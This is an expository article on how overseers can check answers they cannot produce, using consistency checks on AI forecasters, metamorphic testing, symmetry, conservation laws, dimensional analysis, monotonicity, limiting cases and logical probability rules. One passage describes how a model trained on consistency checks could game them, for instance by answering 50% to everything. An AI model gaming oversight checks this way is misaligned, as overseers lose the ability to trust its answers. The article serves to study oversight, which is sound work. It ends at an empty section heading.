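# Kinds of Constraints People Can State on Answers They Cannot Produce

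## Why a constraint can stand in for a missing answer

A person who cannot work out the answer to a question can often still name a property that every correct answer must have. The proposed factors of a large number must multiply back to it, and a proposed route must follow existing roads. Such a property is a *constraint* on the answer (some authors write *invariant*). Constraints matter most to an *overseer*, a person or a weaker system that has to judge answers it could not have produced. Software testers have been in that position for decades, and people who rely on AI systems increasingly are too.

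Forecasting is a simple example. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) asked FutureSearch's forecasting system how likely it was that respiratory infections such as colds would halve in the United States by 2040. After five minutes of web research, the system returned 7%, with 212 sources, and proposed a follow-up question about a smaller reduction, 25% by 2035. Nobody can grade a forecast for either date yet. A rival company's system put the 2040 figure at 8.8% and a human expert put it at 5 to 10%. This agreement is reassuring, but all three may share the same mistake. Waiting may not settle the matter either, because the United States does not routinely count colds, and even a perfect count would show only whether infections had halved, not how likely that had been.

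An overseer who knows nothing about viruses can still run one check on the 2035 question now. The overseer asks the system for the probability that colds fall by a quarter by 2035 and, in a separate conversation, for the probability that they do not. Exactly one of the two will happen, so the correct probabilities sum to one. If the replies are 20% and 70%, at least one is wrong. The gap also gives a minimum size for the error. If the true probability is *p*, the replies miss by |0.2 − *p*| and |0.7 − (1 − *p*)|. These misses add up to at least 0.1 for any *p*, so at least one reply is off by five percentage points or more.

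In forecasting, too, people can no longer assume that they are the better judges. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark ForecastBench, reported in July 2026 that it found no statistically significant difference between several AI systems and superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, though it had last collected the human forecasts in 2024. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, found that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, a lead too small to distinguish from chance. An overseer who disagrees with such a system about colds has little reason to prefer their own number, but the two probabilities must sum to one no matter who forecasts better.

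### Programs without an oracle

Software testers met the same difficulty long before AI forecasters existed. To test a program, they run it and compare its output with the correct output. That comparison needs an *oracle*, which is anything that can tell whether a given output is correct. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, a survey by Barr, Harman and colleagues, traces the term to work by William Howden in 1978. Often there is no oracle. For example, people usually write a complicated numerical simulation because they don't know in advance what it should produce. *How Effectively does Metamorphic Testing Alleviate the Oracle Problem?* (Liu, Kuo and colleagues, 2014) defines the *oracle problem* as the situation where an oracle does not exist or takes too many resources to use. Weyuker's *On Testing Non-Testable Programs* (1982) calls programs in this situation non-testable.

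Sixteen years later Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998), in *Metamorphic Testing*, proposed a way to test them anyway. One example is a program that finds the shortest path between two points in a network. A tester can easily confirm that the reported path exists by looking up each link, but confirming that no shorter path exists is hard in any network of realistic size. If every link runs both ways, though, the shortest distance from *x* to *y* equals the shortest distance from *y* to *x*. A tester can therefore run the program again with the end points swapped and check that the two lengths match, without knowing what either should be.

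Chen and colleagues illustrated this with a faulty version of the program, which always stored the newest distance when it should have kept the smaller of two. Its answer for one journey on a small sample network was not obviously wrong. Asking for the return journey, and for the two legs of the journey separately, exposed the fault. The program had broken a *metamorphic relation*, which is a required relation between a program's outputs on two or more related inputs. Testers normally set aside a test once the program has passed it. Chen and colleagues instead assumed that errors remained and used the input and output of each passed test to build the next one.

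### The general form

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, carried this idea over to AI systems, some of them stronger than any human, and stated it in general terms. Let *f* be the system, and let *x*₁, *x*₂, … be inputs whose true answers *y*₁, *y*₂, … exist but are unknown. The overseer needs two conditions that a person can check: a condition P on the inputs and a condition Q on the answers, chosen so that whenever the inputs satisfy P, the true answers satisfy Q. A system is consistent with respect to this pair if, for all inputs,

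P(*x*₁, *x*₂, …) ⇒ Q(*f*(*x*₁), *f*(*x*₂), …).

Suppose the overseer finds inputs that satisfy P but whose outputs don't satisfy Q. The true answers for those inputs do satisfy Q, so at least one of the outputs is wrong. The overseer can conclude this without knowing any of the true answers.

The table shows several cases in this form. The World Cup and chess examples come from Fluri and colleagues, and the sine example comes from *A Survey on Metamorphic Testing* (Segura, Fraser and colleagues, 2016).

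| Inputs that satisfy P | Condition Q on the true answers |
|---|---|
| A yes-or-no question about the future, and its negation | The two probabilities sum to 1 |
| "Argentina wins the World Cup" and "Argentina survives the group stage" | The second probability is at least as large as the first |
| The angles *x* and π − *x* | The two sines are equal |
| Two points in a network of two-way links, in either order | The two shortest distances are equal |
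| A chess position, and the same position with White and Black exchanged | The two evaluations, each for the player to move, are equal |

A violation does not show which output is wrong. In the example of the colds, the 20%, the 70%, or both may be wrong.

The argument also depends on P being true, which is easy to get wrong. If the question about colds counts infections through December 2035 and its supposed negation counts them through January, the two probabilities need not sum to one, so a different sum doesn't show that the forecaster made a mistake. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) had a language model write thousands of logically related questions, so they added a step in which a model discarded any set that did not fit its intended relation. An overseer who skips that step may blame the forecaster for an error in the questions.

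### What a violation proves and what a pass leaves open

The constraint Q is necessary for correctness but almost never sufficient, because many sets of wrong answers also meet it. Suppose the true probability that colds fall by a quarter is 90%, and the system replies 30% to the question and 70% to its negation. The system passes because the replies sum to one, even though each is off by sixty percentage points. A system that answers 50% to everything always passes this check. Chen and colleagues made the same point about program checkers, which are small programs that verify another program's output. They noted that a rejected output is definitely incorrect, but an accepted one is not guaranteed to be correct.

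More testing does not remove this asymmetry. One counterexample proves a system inconsistent, but Fluri and colleagues note that proving it consistent on every possible input is hard for most properties. Even a complete proof of consistency would not make the forecaster that always answers 50% useful.

A violation proves an error only if the constraint is *hard*, meaning that it holds without exception. The negation rule is hard. A *soft* constraint holds only usually or approximately, so violating it is only evidence of an error. In chess, for example, an engine's evaluation of a position estimates the result under best play by both sides, so it should stay about the same after the engine plays the move it rates highest. It may shift a little, because the game is now one move nearer its end and less uncertain. Fluri and colleagues therefore ignored small discrepancies in this check.

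In practice, overseers often loosen hard constraints as well. A language model may put a candidate's chances at 48% on one run and 50% on the next, and few people would discard a forecaster for that. Paleka and colleagues set their threshold for failure at about the point where the probabilities of two mutually exclusive events add up to 110%. A total of 104% still proves an error, but tolerating such small violations keeps them from obscuring the serious ones. The tolerance also lets some larger errors through, because the size of a violation is only a minimum for the size of the error behind it.

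Papers define *sound* differently. Fluri and colleagues call a check sound if every violation it finds is a real error. Barr and colleagues call an oracle sound if every output it accepts is correct, and complete if it accepts every correct output. A hard constraint is therefore sound in Fluri's sense, but in Barr's sense it is complete and usually far from sound.

### How much a constraint narrows things down

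Satisfying a constraint can be weak evidence that an answer is right, so it helps to consider the *remaining candidates*, which are all the answers or functions, right or wrong, that satisfy every stated constraint. Segura and colleagues give the example of a program that is supposed to compute sines. Few people could say offhand whether −0.5365 is the right output for sin(12), so they test the program with the relation sin(*x*) = sin(π − *x*) instead. The true sine function satisfies that relation, but so do a program that always returns zero, one that returns the sine with its sign flipped, and one that returns the cube of the sine.

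An *anchor* is a correct value known independently, which the overseer uses to choose among the remaining candidates. Liu and colleagues mention sin(π/2) = 1 as a value that testers know without an oracle. This anchor eliminates the program that always returns zero and the program with the flipped sign. It doesn't eliminate the cube of the sine, which also equals 1 at π/2. A second anchor, sin(π/6) = 1/2, does, because the cube gives 1/8 there. Anchors are usually scarce, and they are weak tests by themselves, because a program can be right at these two angles and wrong everywhere else. They are useful for eliminating wrong candidates that a relation cannot eliminate.

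The *miss rate* of a constraint is the share of wrong answers that it lets through. For example, a product must be even if one of its factors is even, and this rule misses about half of wrong answers scattered at random. Real mistakes are often less random. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (Zhang, Gondara and Novikova, 2026) tested two AI models on financial questions and on variants of them, such as rewordings and translations, and 60% of the wrong answers were highly consistent across the variants. A constraint's miss rate can therefore depend on the source of the errors.

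*Coverage* is the share of questions to which a constraint applies. Even an excellent constraint may not apply to the question an overseer needs to check. Turning a chessboard by ninety degrees doesn't change who is winning, provided that there are no pawns, which move in only one direction, and no castling rights. Positions without pawns are rare in games between masters, so this constraint has tiny coverage. Exchanging White and Black, by contrast, works for any position. Similarly, checking that the distance between two points in a network stays the same when they are swapped is a valid test only if the links run both ways.

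### One answer or several

Some constraints apply to a single answer. No sine is larger than 1, a speed cannot be in kilograms, and a simulated collision in a closed system cannot end with more energy than it began with. Testers write such constraints into a program as *assertions*, which Liu and colleagues note can reveal a fault in a single run. A failed assertion also identifies which answer is wrong, because it checks only one.

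Rewording and negation, by contrast, constrain how several answers relate, so the overseer has to question the system at least twice. This can reveal errors that no inspection of one answer would. A 20% chance that colds fall by a quarter is sensible on its own, and so is a 70% chance that they do not, but the two can't both be right because they must add up to 100%. A system that sees both questions at once can make the second number fit the first, and the check then tests little more than whether it can subtract. Paleka and colleagues put each question to the forecaster separately in their checks.

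### Testing with a constraint and training on it

When an overseer uses a constraint only for testing, violations are informative because nobody has trained the system to avoid them. Developers can also use the constraint in training by rewarding the system for satisfying it. This kind of training has a long history in machine learning, but Fluri and colleagues observe that developers typically use it where correct labels are expensive to collect, which differs from cases where nobody knows them.

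Once a system has been trained to satisfy a constraint, satisfying it is weaker evidence that the system's answers are good. The simplest way to repair the replies of 20% and 70% is to add five points to each. They then sum to 100%, but the system has learned nothing about colds. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) tested a mechanical repair of this type in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*. It removed every violation but improved the forecasts' error score by less than 3%. Paleka and colleagues warn that a model could "Goodhart" a consistency measure used in training, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In the extreme case, the model would answer 50% to everything. Paleka and colleagues suggest drawing the checks at random from a large stock, or training an adversary to look for checks that the model will fail, so that training can't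 fit the model to a few known checks. A simpler precaution is to keep some constraints out of training and use them only for testing.

An overseer needs to know which kinds of constraint rule out the most wrong answers, since some eliminate nearly all of them and others hardly any. The overseer also needs to know which of those kinds are available in fields where AI systems match or exceed people, because those fields offer the fewest other ways to catch a mistake.

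## Constraints from mathematics and physics

Teachers of mathematics and physics train students to use this kind of constraint. Polya (1945), in *How to Solve It*, takes the formula for the diagonal of a box with edges *a*, *b* and *c*, √(*a*² + *b*² + *c*²), and lists questions a student can ask about it without repeating the derivation. Does the formula stay the same if *a*, *b* and *c* trade places? Does the diagonal grow when the height grows? If the height shrinks to zero, does the formula become the one for a flat rectangle? Does it still hold after a switch from feet to inches? A "no" to any of these would show "a serious flaw in the result".

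Polya's questions are based on symmetry, monotonicity, limiting cases and dimensional analysis. Physics adds conservation laws. An overseer can often state such constraints even if they know very little about the problem, but each kind catches different mistakes.

### Symmetry and invariance

A symmetry of a thing is a change that leaves it the same. If *gx* is the input *x* after the change *g*, a function *f* is *invariant* under *g* when *f*(*gx*) = *f*(*x*) for every *x*. It is *equivariant* when *f*(*gx*) = *g*′*f*(*x*) for every *x*, where *g*′ is a change to the output that the overseer knows in advance. An example is an odd function, for which *f*(−*x*) = −*f*(*x*).

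The determinant is a single number computed from a square grid of numbers. For a grid with rows (*a*, *b*) and (*c*, *d*), it equals *ad* − *bc*. The standard formula for a ten-by-ten grid adds up 3,628,800 products, too many to work out by hand. But at every size, turning the rows into columns (transposing) leaves the determinant unchanged, and swapping two rows flips its sign. For example, the grid with rows (3, 1) and (4, 2) has determinant 3 × 2 − 1 × 4 = 2. Its transpose, with rows (3, 4) and (1, 2), also has determinant 2, while swapping the original rows gives 4 × 1 − 2 × 3 = −2. An overseer can therefore submit a ten-by-ten grid as it stands, then transposed, then with two rows swapped, and check that the first two replies match and the third has the opposite sign.

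Suppose a faulty program adds where it should subtract and returns *ad* + *bc*. It returns 10 for both the small grid and its transpose, so the transpose check misses the fault. It also returns 10 after the row swap, which exposes the fault because a correct program's answer would have changed sign. A program that returns twice the determinant, or the determinant cubed, passes both checks on every grid, because doubling and cubing preserve both equality and a change of sign.

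A non-expert would have to look up the rule about swapping rows, but many other symmetries are obvious. The University of Maryland's *Units, limits, and symmetries*, a handout for physics students, describes two bodies of mass *m*₁ and *m*₂ that circle each other at a distance *a*. One proposed formula for the frequency of rotation is √(*G*(2*m*₁ + *m*₂)/*a*³), where *G* is the gravitational constant. It must be wrong, because swapping the names of the bodies would change the result. The correct formula has *m*₁ + *m*₂ in place of 2*m*₁ + *m*₂. This test would not rule out a formula with *m*₁*m*₂/(*m*₁ + *m*₂) there instead, which is also symmetric but wrong.

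In *A Method for Learning from Hints*, Abu-Mostafa describes how to train a program to approximate an unknown function using hints, which are properties the function is known to have. Equivalently, a hint is a set of functions that includes the right one. One kind of hint is an invariance, meaning that certain pairs of inputs should give the same output. To measure how badly a candidate breaks an invariance, he averages the squared difference between its two outputs over such pairs. A perfect candidate scores zero, but so does one that gives every input the same output.

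Many symmetries hold only approximately, usually because the surroundings differ a little from place to place. A ball dropped from thirty metres higher up accelerates about one part in 100,000 less, because it is farther from the centre of the Earth. Other symmetries hold only for small changes. A program that reads handwritten digits should give the same answer when a digit is rotated slightly, but half a turn makes a 6 into a 9.

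Some symmetries are continuous, meaning that one can apply them by any amount. For example, an experimenter can move a laboratory sideways by any distance, whereas the names of two stars are either swapped or not. In 1918 the mathematician Emmy Noether published a theorem about systems with conservative forces, such as gravity. It shows that each continuous symmetry of a system's *action* has a corresponding conserved quantity, meaning one that never changes. The action is a quantity added up over the whole motion, from which physicists derive the equations of motion. If the physics is the same in every place, the system conserves momentum, and if it is the same at all times, the system conserves energy. Symmetry under rotation gives conservation of angular momentum.

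### Conservation laws

Under a conservation law, the total of some quantity *Q* in an isolated system stays the same whatever happens within it: *Q*(before) = *Q*(after). In *Conservation of Energy*, Feynman compares this to a bishop in chess that starts on a red square and is still on one after any number of moves. An overseer can therefore check the end of a process without following the steps in between. According to the FAMU-FSU College of Engineering, conservation laws are normally the most trusted source of information about complex and poorly understood systems such as atomic nuclei.

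People had some grasp of conservation laws long before they could prove them. Wigner (1964), in *Symmetry and conservation laws*, writes that people instinctively recognized the energy law in mechanics even before Galileo. According to a note in the article, Leonardo da Vinci postulated that perpetual motion is impossible. Someone who accepts that postulate can reject a design for a perpetual motion machine without finding its flaw.

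A collision shows how much such laws can pin down. A 2 kg ball moving at 3 m/s hits a 1 kg ball at rest, and the two bounce apart along the same line with no loss of kinetic energy (physicists call such a collision *elastic*). Let *v* be the heavy ball's final velocity and *w* the light ball's. Momentum is mass times velocity, so the total beforehand is 6 kg m/s, and kinetic energy is half the mass times the velocity squared, which gives 9 joules. The two laws require

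2*v* + *w* = 6 and *v*² + *w*²/2 = 9.

Either equation alone has infinitely many solutions. Substituting *w* = 6 − 2*v* into the energy equation and simplifying gives *v*² − 4*v* + 3 = 0, so *v* is 1 or 3, and the candidates for (*v*, *w*) are (1, 4) m/s and (3, 0) m/s. In the (3, 0) solution, the heavy ball continues at 3 m/s and the light ball stays at rest, as if they had never met. To choose (1, 4), the overseer needs a third fact, that one ball cannot pass through the other. The University of Central Florida's *Elastic Collisions in One Dimension* has a similar example, in which a 0.5 kg object at 4 m/s hits a 3.5 kg object at rest. The equations allow the small object to end at 4 m/s or −3 m/s, and the textbook discards 4 m/s because it is the initial condition.

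A conservation law cannot rule out the answer "nothing happened", because a system that does not change keeps every quantity constant. Similarly, a forecaster that always answers 50% satisfies the rule that the probabilities of an event and its complement must sum to 1.

Wrong answers to the collision problem tend to violate a conservation law. If a system replies that both balls end at 2 m/s, the momentum is right, but the kinetic energy is only 6 joules. As a problem gets bigger, though, the laws fix a smaller part of the answer. On a flat table the balls can fly off at angles, and Eastern Illinois University's *Elastic Collisions* counts three equations for four unknowns, so one must be determined some other way. In three dimensions, energy and momentum remove only four of the 3*n* numbers that describe the final momenta of *n* particles, so with ten particles, 26 numbers remain free.

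Feynman writes that the conservation of energy has no known exception, but it applies to a system only if no energy has been added or removed. He imagines a mother who counts her son's 28 indestructible blocks every evening. One day she finds 26, because the window was open and two are outside. Another day she finds 30, because a friend came to play and left some behind. An overseer who finds energy missing from an answer should check whether energy could have left the system before concluding that the answer is wrong.

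People can also easily apply the law to the wrong kind of energy. Large objects never bounce perfectly, as the University of Central Florida notes, since friction and sound always carry off some kinetic energy. The energy equation for the two balls is therefore a soft constraint in practice. A weaker version is a hard constraint, provided that nothing in the balls releases stored energy: the kinetic energy afterwards can't exceed 9 joules. Together with momentum and the fact that the balls can't pass through each other, this puts the heavy ball's final velocity between 1 m/s, for a perfect bounce, and 2 m/s, for balls that stick together. The overseer gets a range instead of a single answer, but the range holds for real balls.

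Computer simulations often conserve energy only approximately, so an overseer who checks for conservation has to decide how much drift to tolerate. *Strategies for Solving Problems* (Morin 2007) gives a short program for a mass on a frictionless spring, which starts at rest at *x* = 2 and accelerates at −5*x*. With steps of 0.01 seconds, the program puts the mass at 1.965 after three seconds, but the correct value is 1.822. An overseer who could not solve the equation might still compute the energy at the start and end and find that it had grown by about 16%, because each of the 300 steps multiplies the energy by 1.0005. With steps of 0.001 seconds, the program returns 1.836 and the energy grows by 1.5%. A program can also conserve energy exactly and still be wrong, for example by leaving the mass at *x* = 2 forever.

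### Dimensional analysis

Both sides of an equation must have the same units. A length cannot equal a mass, and the sine of a length has no meaning because functions like sine take only pure numbers as input. TU Delft's *Introduction to classical mechanics* notes that checking units requires no detailed knowledge of the system. The rule reflects a symmetry. Physical laws do not depend on the choice of units, so a correct formula must hold whether people measure in feet or inches.

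The general result is the Buckingham pi theorem. If a physically meaningful equation relates *n* variables involving *k* independent dimensions, such as mass, length and time, one can rewrite it in terms of *n* − *k* dimensionless quantities. Each is a product of powers of the original variables in which the units cancel.

Take a pendulum that swings through a small angle. Its period *T*, the time for one full swing back and forth, might depend on its length *L*, its mass *m* and the acceleration due to gravity *g*. With the period itself that makes four variables and three dimensions, so there is one dimensionless quantity. Morin finds such combinations by writing a general product, here *m*ᵃ*L*ᵇ*g*ᶜ, and matching units. The result must be in seconds. Nothing else contains kilograms, so *a* = 0. The metres must cancel, so *b* + *c* = 0. Since *g* is in metres per second squared, the seconds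 require −2*c* = 1. Hence *c* = −½ and *b* = ½, and the period must be

*T* = *k*√(*L*/*g*)

for some pure number *k*. A person who has never studied mechanics now knows that the mass makes no difference and that a pendulum four times as long takes twice as long to swing.

If a system claims that a pendulum's period is *L*/*g*, where *L* is its length and *g* is gravitational acceleration, the overseer can reject the answer because *L*/*g* is in seconds squared. But checking units can't determine the constant *k* in the correct formula, *k*√(*L*/*g*). For small swings, *k* is 2π, so a pendulum one metre long has a period of 2.006 seconds. Without the 2π, the formula still passes the units check but gives 0.319 seconds.

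The University of Maryland's handout describes a daredevil fired from a cannon at speed *v* and angle θ, and offers five formulas for how far he flies. Checking units eliminates four. One takes the sine of an acceleration, and the other three have the wrong units. The fifth, (2*v*²/*g*) sin θ, is in metres, and the handout marks it only as possibly right. It is wrong, because the correct formula has another factor of cos θ. A later version of the exercises warns that dimensional analysis cannot reveal a missing factor of 2 or of cos θ.

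The overseer also has to list the right variables, which requires some knowledge of physics. Morin points out that the pendulum's maximum angle is easy to forget because it has no units. Including it makes *k* an unknown function of the angle. A pendulum released from horizontal takes about 1.18 times as long per swing as one released from near the vertical, so *T* = 2π√(*L*/*g*) is an approximation that gets worse as the swing widens. Choosing the wrong force is a worse mistake, as Morin's exercises on vibrating objects show. Given a star's radius *R*, its density ρ and the gravitational constant *G*, the units require its vibration frequency to be proportional to √(*G*ρ), whatever the radius. A vibrating water drop is held together by surface tension *S* instead of gravity, and its frequency is proportional to √(*S*/(ρ*R*³)). If an overseer picks the wrong force, a formula for the wrong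 object will pass the units check and the right one may look suspicious.

Matching units also works only if a finite answer exists. Suppose air drag slows an object of mass *m* with a force *bv*², and someone asks how far it travels before it stops. The units give a distance of *m*/*b* times a pure number. But no number is right, because the object never stops and the distance grows without limit, roughly as the logarithm of time.

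### Monotonicity

A function is monotonic if, as its input rises, its output either never falls (*f*(*x*) ≤ *f*(*x*′) whenever *x* ≤ *x*′) or never rises. People often know that a quantity is monotonic in some input even when they cannot calculate the quantity. *Monotonicity Hints* (Sill and Abu-Mostafa, 1996) applied this idea to credit card applications and a medical diagnosis problem. A bank clerk may not know what an applicant's exact score should be but still be sure that a higher income shouldn't lower it if everything else stays the same.

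The simplest check needs no known values. A longer pendulum has a longer period, so if a system gives 2.0 seconds for a pendulum one metre long and 1.9 seconds for one of 1.2 metres, at least one answer is wrong. Abu-Mostafa scores such a pair by the squared difference between the two outputs if they are in the wrong order and by zero otherwise. This check cannot detect errors that preserve order, so a system that doubled or squared every correct period would pass every comparison.

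If the overseer knows some values, the ordering puts bounds on others. Suppose the overseer has timed a pendulum of 0.25 metres at 1.00 seconds and one of 4 metres at 4.01 seconds. The period for one metre must lie between them. This rules out the 0.319 seconds that passed the units check, but not 1.1 or 3.9 seconds, though the true period is 2.01 seconds. If the overseer times pendulums of 0.9 and 1.1 metres, the bounds tighten to 1.90 and 2.10 seconds, and any answer between them is right to within about a tenth of a second. However, an overseer who can time pendulums that close to one metre has little need for the system's answer.

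Dimensional analysis gives a stronger constraint from the same measurements. It shows that a pendulum's period is proportional to the square root of its length, so the 0.25-metre pendulum's period of 1.00 seconds is enough to predict the period at one metre. One metre is four times as long, so the period doubles to 2.00 seconds. When the overseer knows the direction of an effect but has no formula for its size, they can still use monotonicity as a constraint.

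When a monotonic constraint fails, it is usually because something else has changed too. A one-metre pendulum released from horizontal takes 2.37 seconds per swing, while a 1.2-metre pendulum swinging gently takes 2.20 seconds. An overseer who expected the longer pendulum to take longer would wrongly accuse a correct system of a mistake. Some relationships also reverse. Health risks rise with body weight above a certain point and fall with it below that point, so a monotonic constraint is valid only on one side.

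### Limiting cases

People often know the right answer at an extreme, even when they don't know it in between. A limiting case requires *f*(*x*) to approach a known number or a known simpler formula as *x* approaches some extreme value. Morin observes that people's intuition is much better for extreme cases than for ordinary ones.

The daredevil's formula fails such a test. If the cannon points straight up, he should land where he started, but (2*v*²/*g*) sin θ puts him 184 metres away at a launch speed of 30 m/s. The formula for the two orbiting bodies that used *m*₁*m*₂/(*m*₁ + *m*₂) also fails. When one mass is tiny compared with the other, like a satellite's beside the Earth's, the formula predicts that the satellite almost stops, but real satellites in low orbits go round in about ninety minutes.

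One of Morin's exercises offers five formulas for the volume of a cone frustum, which is a cone without its tip, with height *h*, base radius *b* and top radius *a*:

- (π*h*/3)(*a*² + *b*²)
- (π*h*/2)(*a*² + *b*²)
- (π*h*/3)(*a*² + *ab* + *b*²)
- (π*h*/3)(*a*⁴ + *b*⁴)/(*a*² + *b*²)
- π*hab*

Checking units eliminates none of the five, since all have the units of volume. Checking symmetry in *a* and *b*, which the formula must have because turning the frustum upside down doesn't change its volume, eliminates none either. But if *a* = *b*, the shape is a cylinder of volume π*a*²*h*, which eliminates the first and the fourth. If *a* = 0, it is a full cone of volume π*b*²*h*/3, which eliminates the second and the fifth and leaves only the third. If the overseer knows that the formula has the form π*h*(*p*(*a*² + *b*²) + *qab*) for some numbers *p* and *q*, the two cases force both numbers to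 be 1/3. Without that knowledge, many other formulas are right for the cylinder and the cone but wrong for the frustums in between.

The check can fail if the overseer is mistaken about the extreme case. If no energy is lost when a very heavy ball hits a very light one at rest, the light ball moves off at twice the heavy ball's speed, a result Morin calls unexpected. An overseer who assumed that the light ball would leave at the heavy ball's speed would reject a correct formula.

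Limiting cases are also approximate everywhere except at the limit itself. Just after release, a beach ball falls almost as if there were no air, so a formula with air drag should give a speed close to *gt* after a short time *t*. How short depends on the drag. Morin notes that a year is short in the evolution of a galaxy and a hundredth of a second is long in a nuclear process, so a quantity is small only in comparison with another of the same kind. For the beach ball, the comparison is with the time drag takes to have a large effect. At one hundredth of that time, the drag formula and *gt* should still differ by about half a percent, and an overseer should not count the gap as a violation.

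Checking an answer against several kinds of constraint helps because they tend to miss different errors. The table shows the results of applying four of Polya's tests to five wrong formulas for the diagonal of a box.

| Wrong formula for the diagonal | Unchanged if *a*, *b*, *c* trade places | Grows with *c* | Becomes √(*a*² + *b*²) at *c* = 0 | Right units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* + *b* + *c* | yes | yes | no | yes |
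| √(*a*² + *b*² + 2*c*²) | no | yes | yes | yes |
| √(*a*² + *b*² − *c*²) | no | no | yes | yes |
| √(*a*² + *b*² + *c*²) + *abc* | yes | yes | yes | no |
| √(*a*² + *b*² + *c*²) + *abc*/(*a*² + *b*² + *c*²) | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The last formula passes every check, but for a cube with edges of one metre it gives 2.07 metres instead of 1.73. Williams, in *Introduction to Oscillations and Waves*, calls an expression that survives such checks "not definitely wrong". No student would write that formula by accident, because it takes deliberate effort to build an error that passes every test. The checks therefore catch honest mistakes better than the number of wrong formulas that could pass them would suggest. That may not hold for a system trained to pass the same checks.

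## Constraints from language, logic, probability and reversible tasks

Most questions people ask AI systems involve no formula, so an overseer cannot check units or limiting cases. But anyone who can read a question can reword it, negate it or join it to another with "and", and logic then determines how the answers must relate. An overseer can also reverse some tasks and check whether the result matches the original input. These constraints apply to far more questions than those from physics, but many also rule out fewer wrong answers.

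### Rewording and negating a question

Let *F*(*A*) be the probability that a forecaster gives to an event *A*. If *A* and *B* are two descriptions of the same event, then

*F*(*A*) = *F*(*B*).

The negation rule from the example of the colds, with not-*A* for the event that *A* does not happen, is

*F*(*A*) + *F*(not-*A*) = 1.

The rule for paraphrases also covers answers that are not probabilities. A system that names a city as a country's capital should name the same city when the question is reworded.

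A violation proves an error only if the overseer has written the second question correctly. When the second question negates the first, the usual mistake is in the boundary case. Fluri and colleagues pair the question of whether women will make up over half of the US Senate in 2035 with the question of whether they will make up half or less. If the overseer wrote "less than half" instead, neither question would cover a Senate of 50 women and 50 men, and a perfect forecaster's two probabilities would sum to less than one.

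Paraphrases can also go wrong by changing a question's deadline. Another of Fluri and colleagues' pairs is about whether Cavendish bananas will fall below 50% of global banana exports "by 2035" or "before 2035". If the share first drops below half in March 2035, the answer to the second version is no, but the answer to the first depends on whether "by 2035" includes the year itself. Paleka and colleagues reproduce a question from the forecasting site Metaculus whose title is about people landing on Mars before 2030, but whose detailed terms accept any landing up to 31 December 2030. An overseer who reworded the title would set a deadline a year earlier than one who reworded the terms.

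Language models make the same kind of mistake when they write paraphrases. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards*, a 2025 paper on question answering, describes a model that turned a question about a person's nationality into one about their ethnic background. "American" answers only the original question. Showing the model the correct answer while it wrote the paraphrases solved the problem. Without the answer, accuracy on the paraphrased questions fell from 37.0% to 27.4%. An overseer who doesn't know the answer can't show it to the model.

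Someone therefore has to judge whether two questions are the same. *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (2026) requires that each question entail the other and that both have the same correct answer. A question about a percentage share is not equivalent to one about a ratio, since a group that is 75% women has a women-to-men ratio of three to one. In *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026), a language model also judges whether the two versions have the same assumptions. Judging equivalence is usually much easier than answering the question, but it can still take expertise. A layperson might swap "robbery" for "burglary" without noticing that they are different crimes, and then fault a system that answers legal questions for giving two different answers, even though both are correct.

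Even perfectly worded checks let many wrong answers through. A forecaster that answers 50% to everything passes both the paraphrase check and the negation check, because its answer never changes. So does a forecaster that reports 1 − *p* whenever the correct probability is *p*. It gives 10% to an event that deserves 90% and 90% to its negation, and it gives the same two numbers however the overseer words the question.

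### Ten checks on related forecasts

To catch such forecasters, an overseer needs questions with richer logical connections. Paleka and colleagues use ten checks, which the table sorts into six groups. The last two columns show how the forecaster that always answers 50% and the backwards one do on each group. "Fails" means that some questions of that type expose the forecaster.

| Group | Condition | Always 50% | Backwards |
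|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | *F*(*A*) + *F*(not-*A*) = 1 | passes | passes |
| Paraphrase | *F*(*A*) = *F*(*B*) if *A* and *B* are equivalent | passes | passes |
| Implication | *F*(*A*) ≤ *F*(*B*) if *A* implies *B* | passes | fails |
| And/or | *F*(*A* and *B*) is at least *F*(*A*) + *F*(*B*) − 1 and at most the smaller of *F*(*A*) and *F*(*B*) | passes | fails |
| And/or | *F*(*A* or *B*) is at least the larger of *F*(*A*) and *F*(*B*) and at most their sum | passes | fails |
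| And/or | *F*(*A*) + *F*(*B*) = *F*(*A* and *B*) + *F*(*A* or *B*) | passes | passes |
| And/or | *F*(*A* or *B*) = *F*(*A*) + *F*(*B* but not *A*) | fails | fails |
| Conditional probability | *F*(*A*) × *F*(*B* given *A*) = *F*(*A* and *B*) | fails | fails |
| Conditional probability | *F*(*A*) × *F*(*B* given *A*) × *F*(*C* given *A* and *B*) = *F*(*A* and *B* and *C*) | fails | fails |
| Expected evidence | *F*(*A*) = *F*(*A* given *B*) × *F*(*B*) + *F*(*A* given not-*B*) × (1 − *F*(*B*)) | passes | fails |

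The forecaster that always answers 50% passes seven of the ten. It fails a test of conditional forecasts only if the overseer also asks for the probability of both events together. A 50% chance of *A*, and a 50% chance of *B* if *A* happens, imply a 25% chance of both, but the forecaster answers 50% there too. Fluri and colleagues test conditional forecasts with Bayes' rule, *F*(*A* given *B*) × *F*(*B*) = *F*(*B* given *A*) × *F*(*A*), which the forecaster passes because both sides equal 0.25.

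The expected evidence rule requires a forecast to equal the average of what the forecaster would predict if some other event happens and if it doesn't, weighted by the probability of each. An example from Paleka and colleagues, written before the 2026 midterm elections, combines the chance that the space industry's annual revenue passes $1 trillion by the end of 2027 with the chance that Democrats win the House of Representatives. Suppose a forecaster gives the revenue target a 20% chance if the Democrats win and 30% if they don't. Its overall forecast must then lie between 20% and 30%, however likely it thinks a Democratic win is. If it answers 35%, an overseer who knows nothing about the space industry can tell that at least one of the three forecasts is wrong.

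Combined questions are harder to write than negations. Joining two arbitrary questions can produce an absurd one, such as what SpaceX will be worth if Sri Lanka's rice harvest grows, so Paleka and colleagues had a language model score how relevant the questions in each pair were to each other. Each combined event also needed detailed terms, and they found that only the newest models of the time could write these properly.

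### Coherence and guaranteed profits

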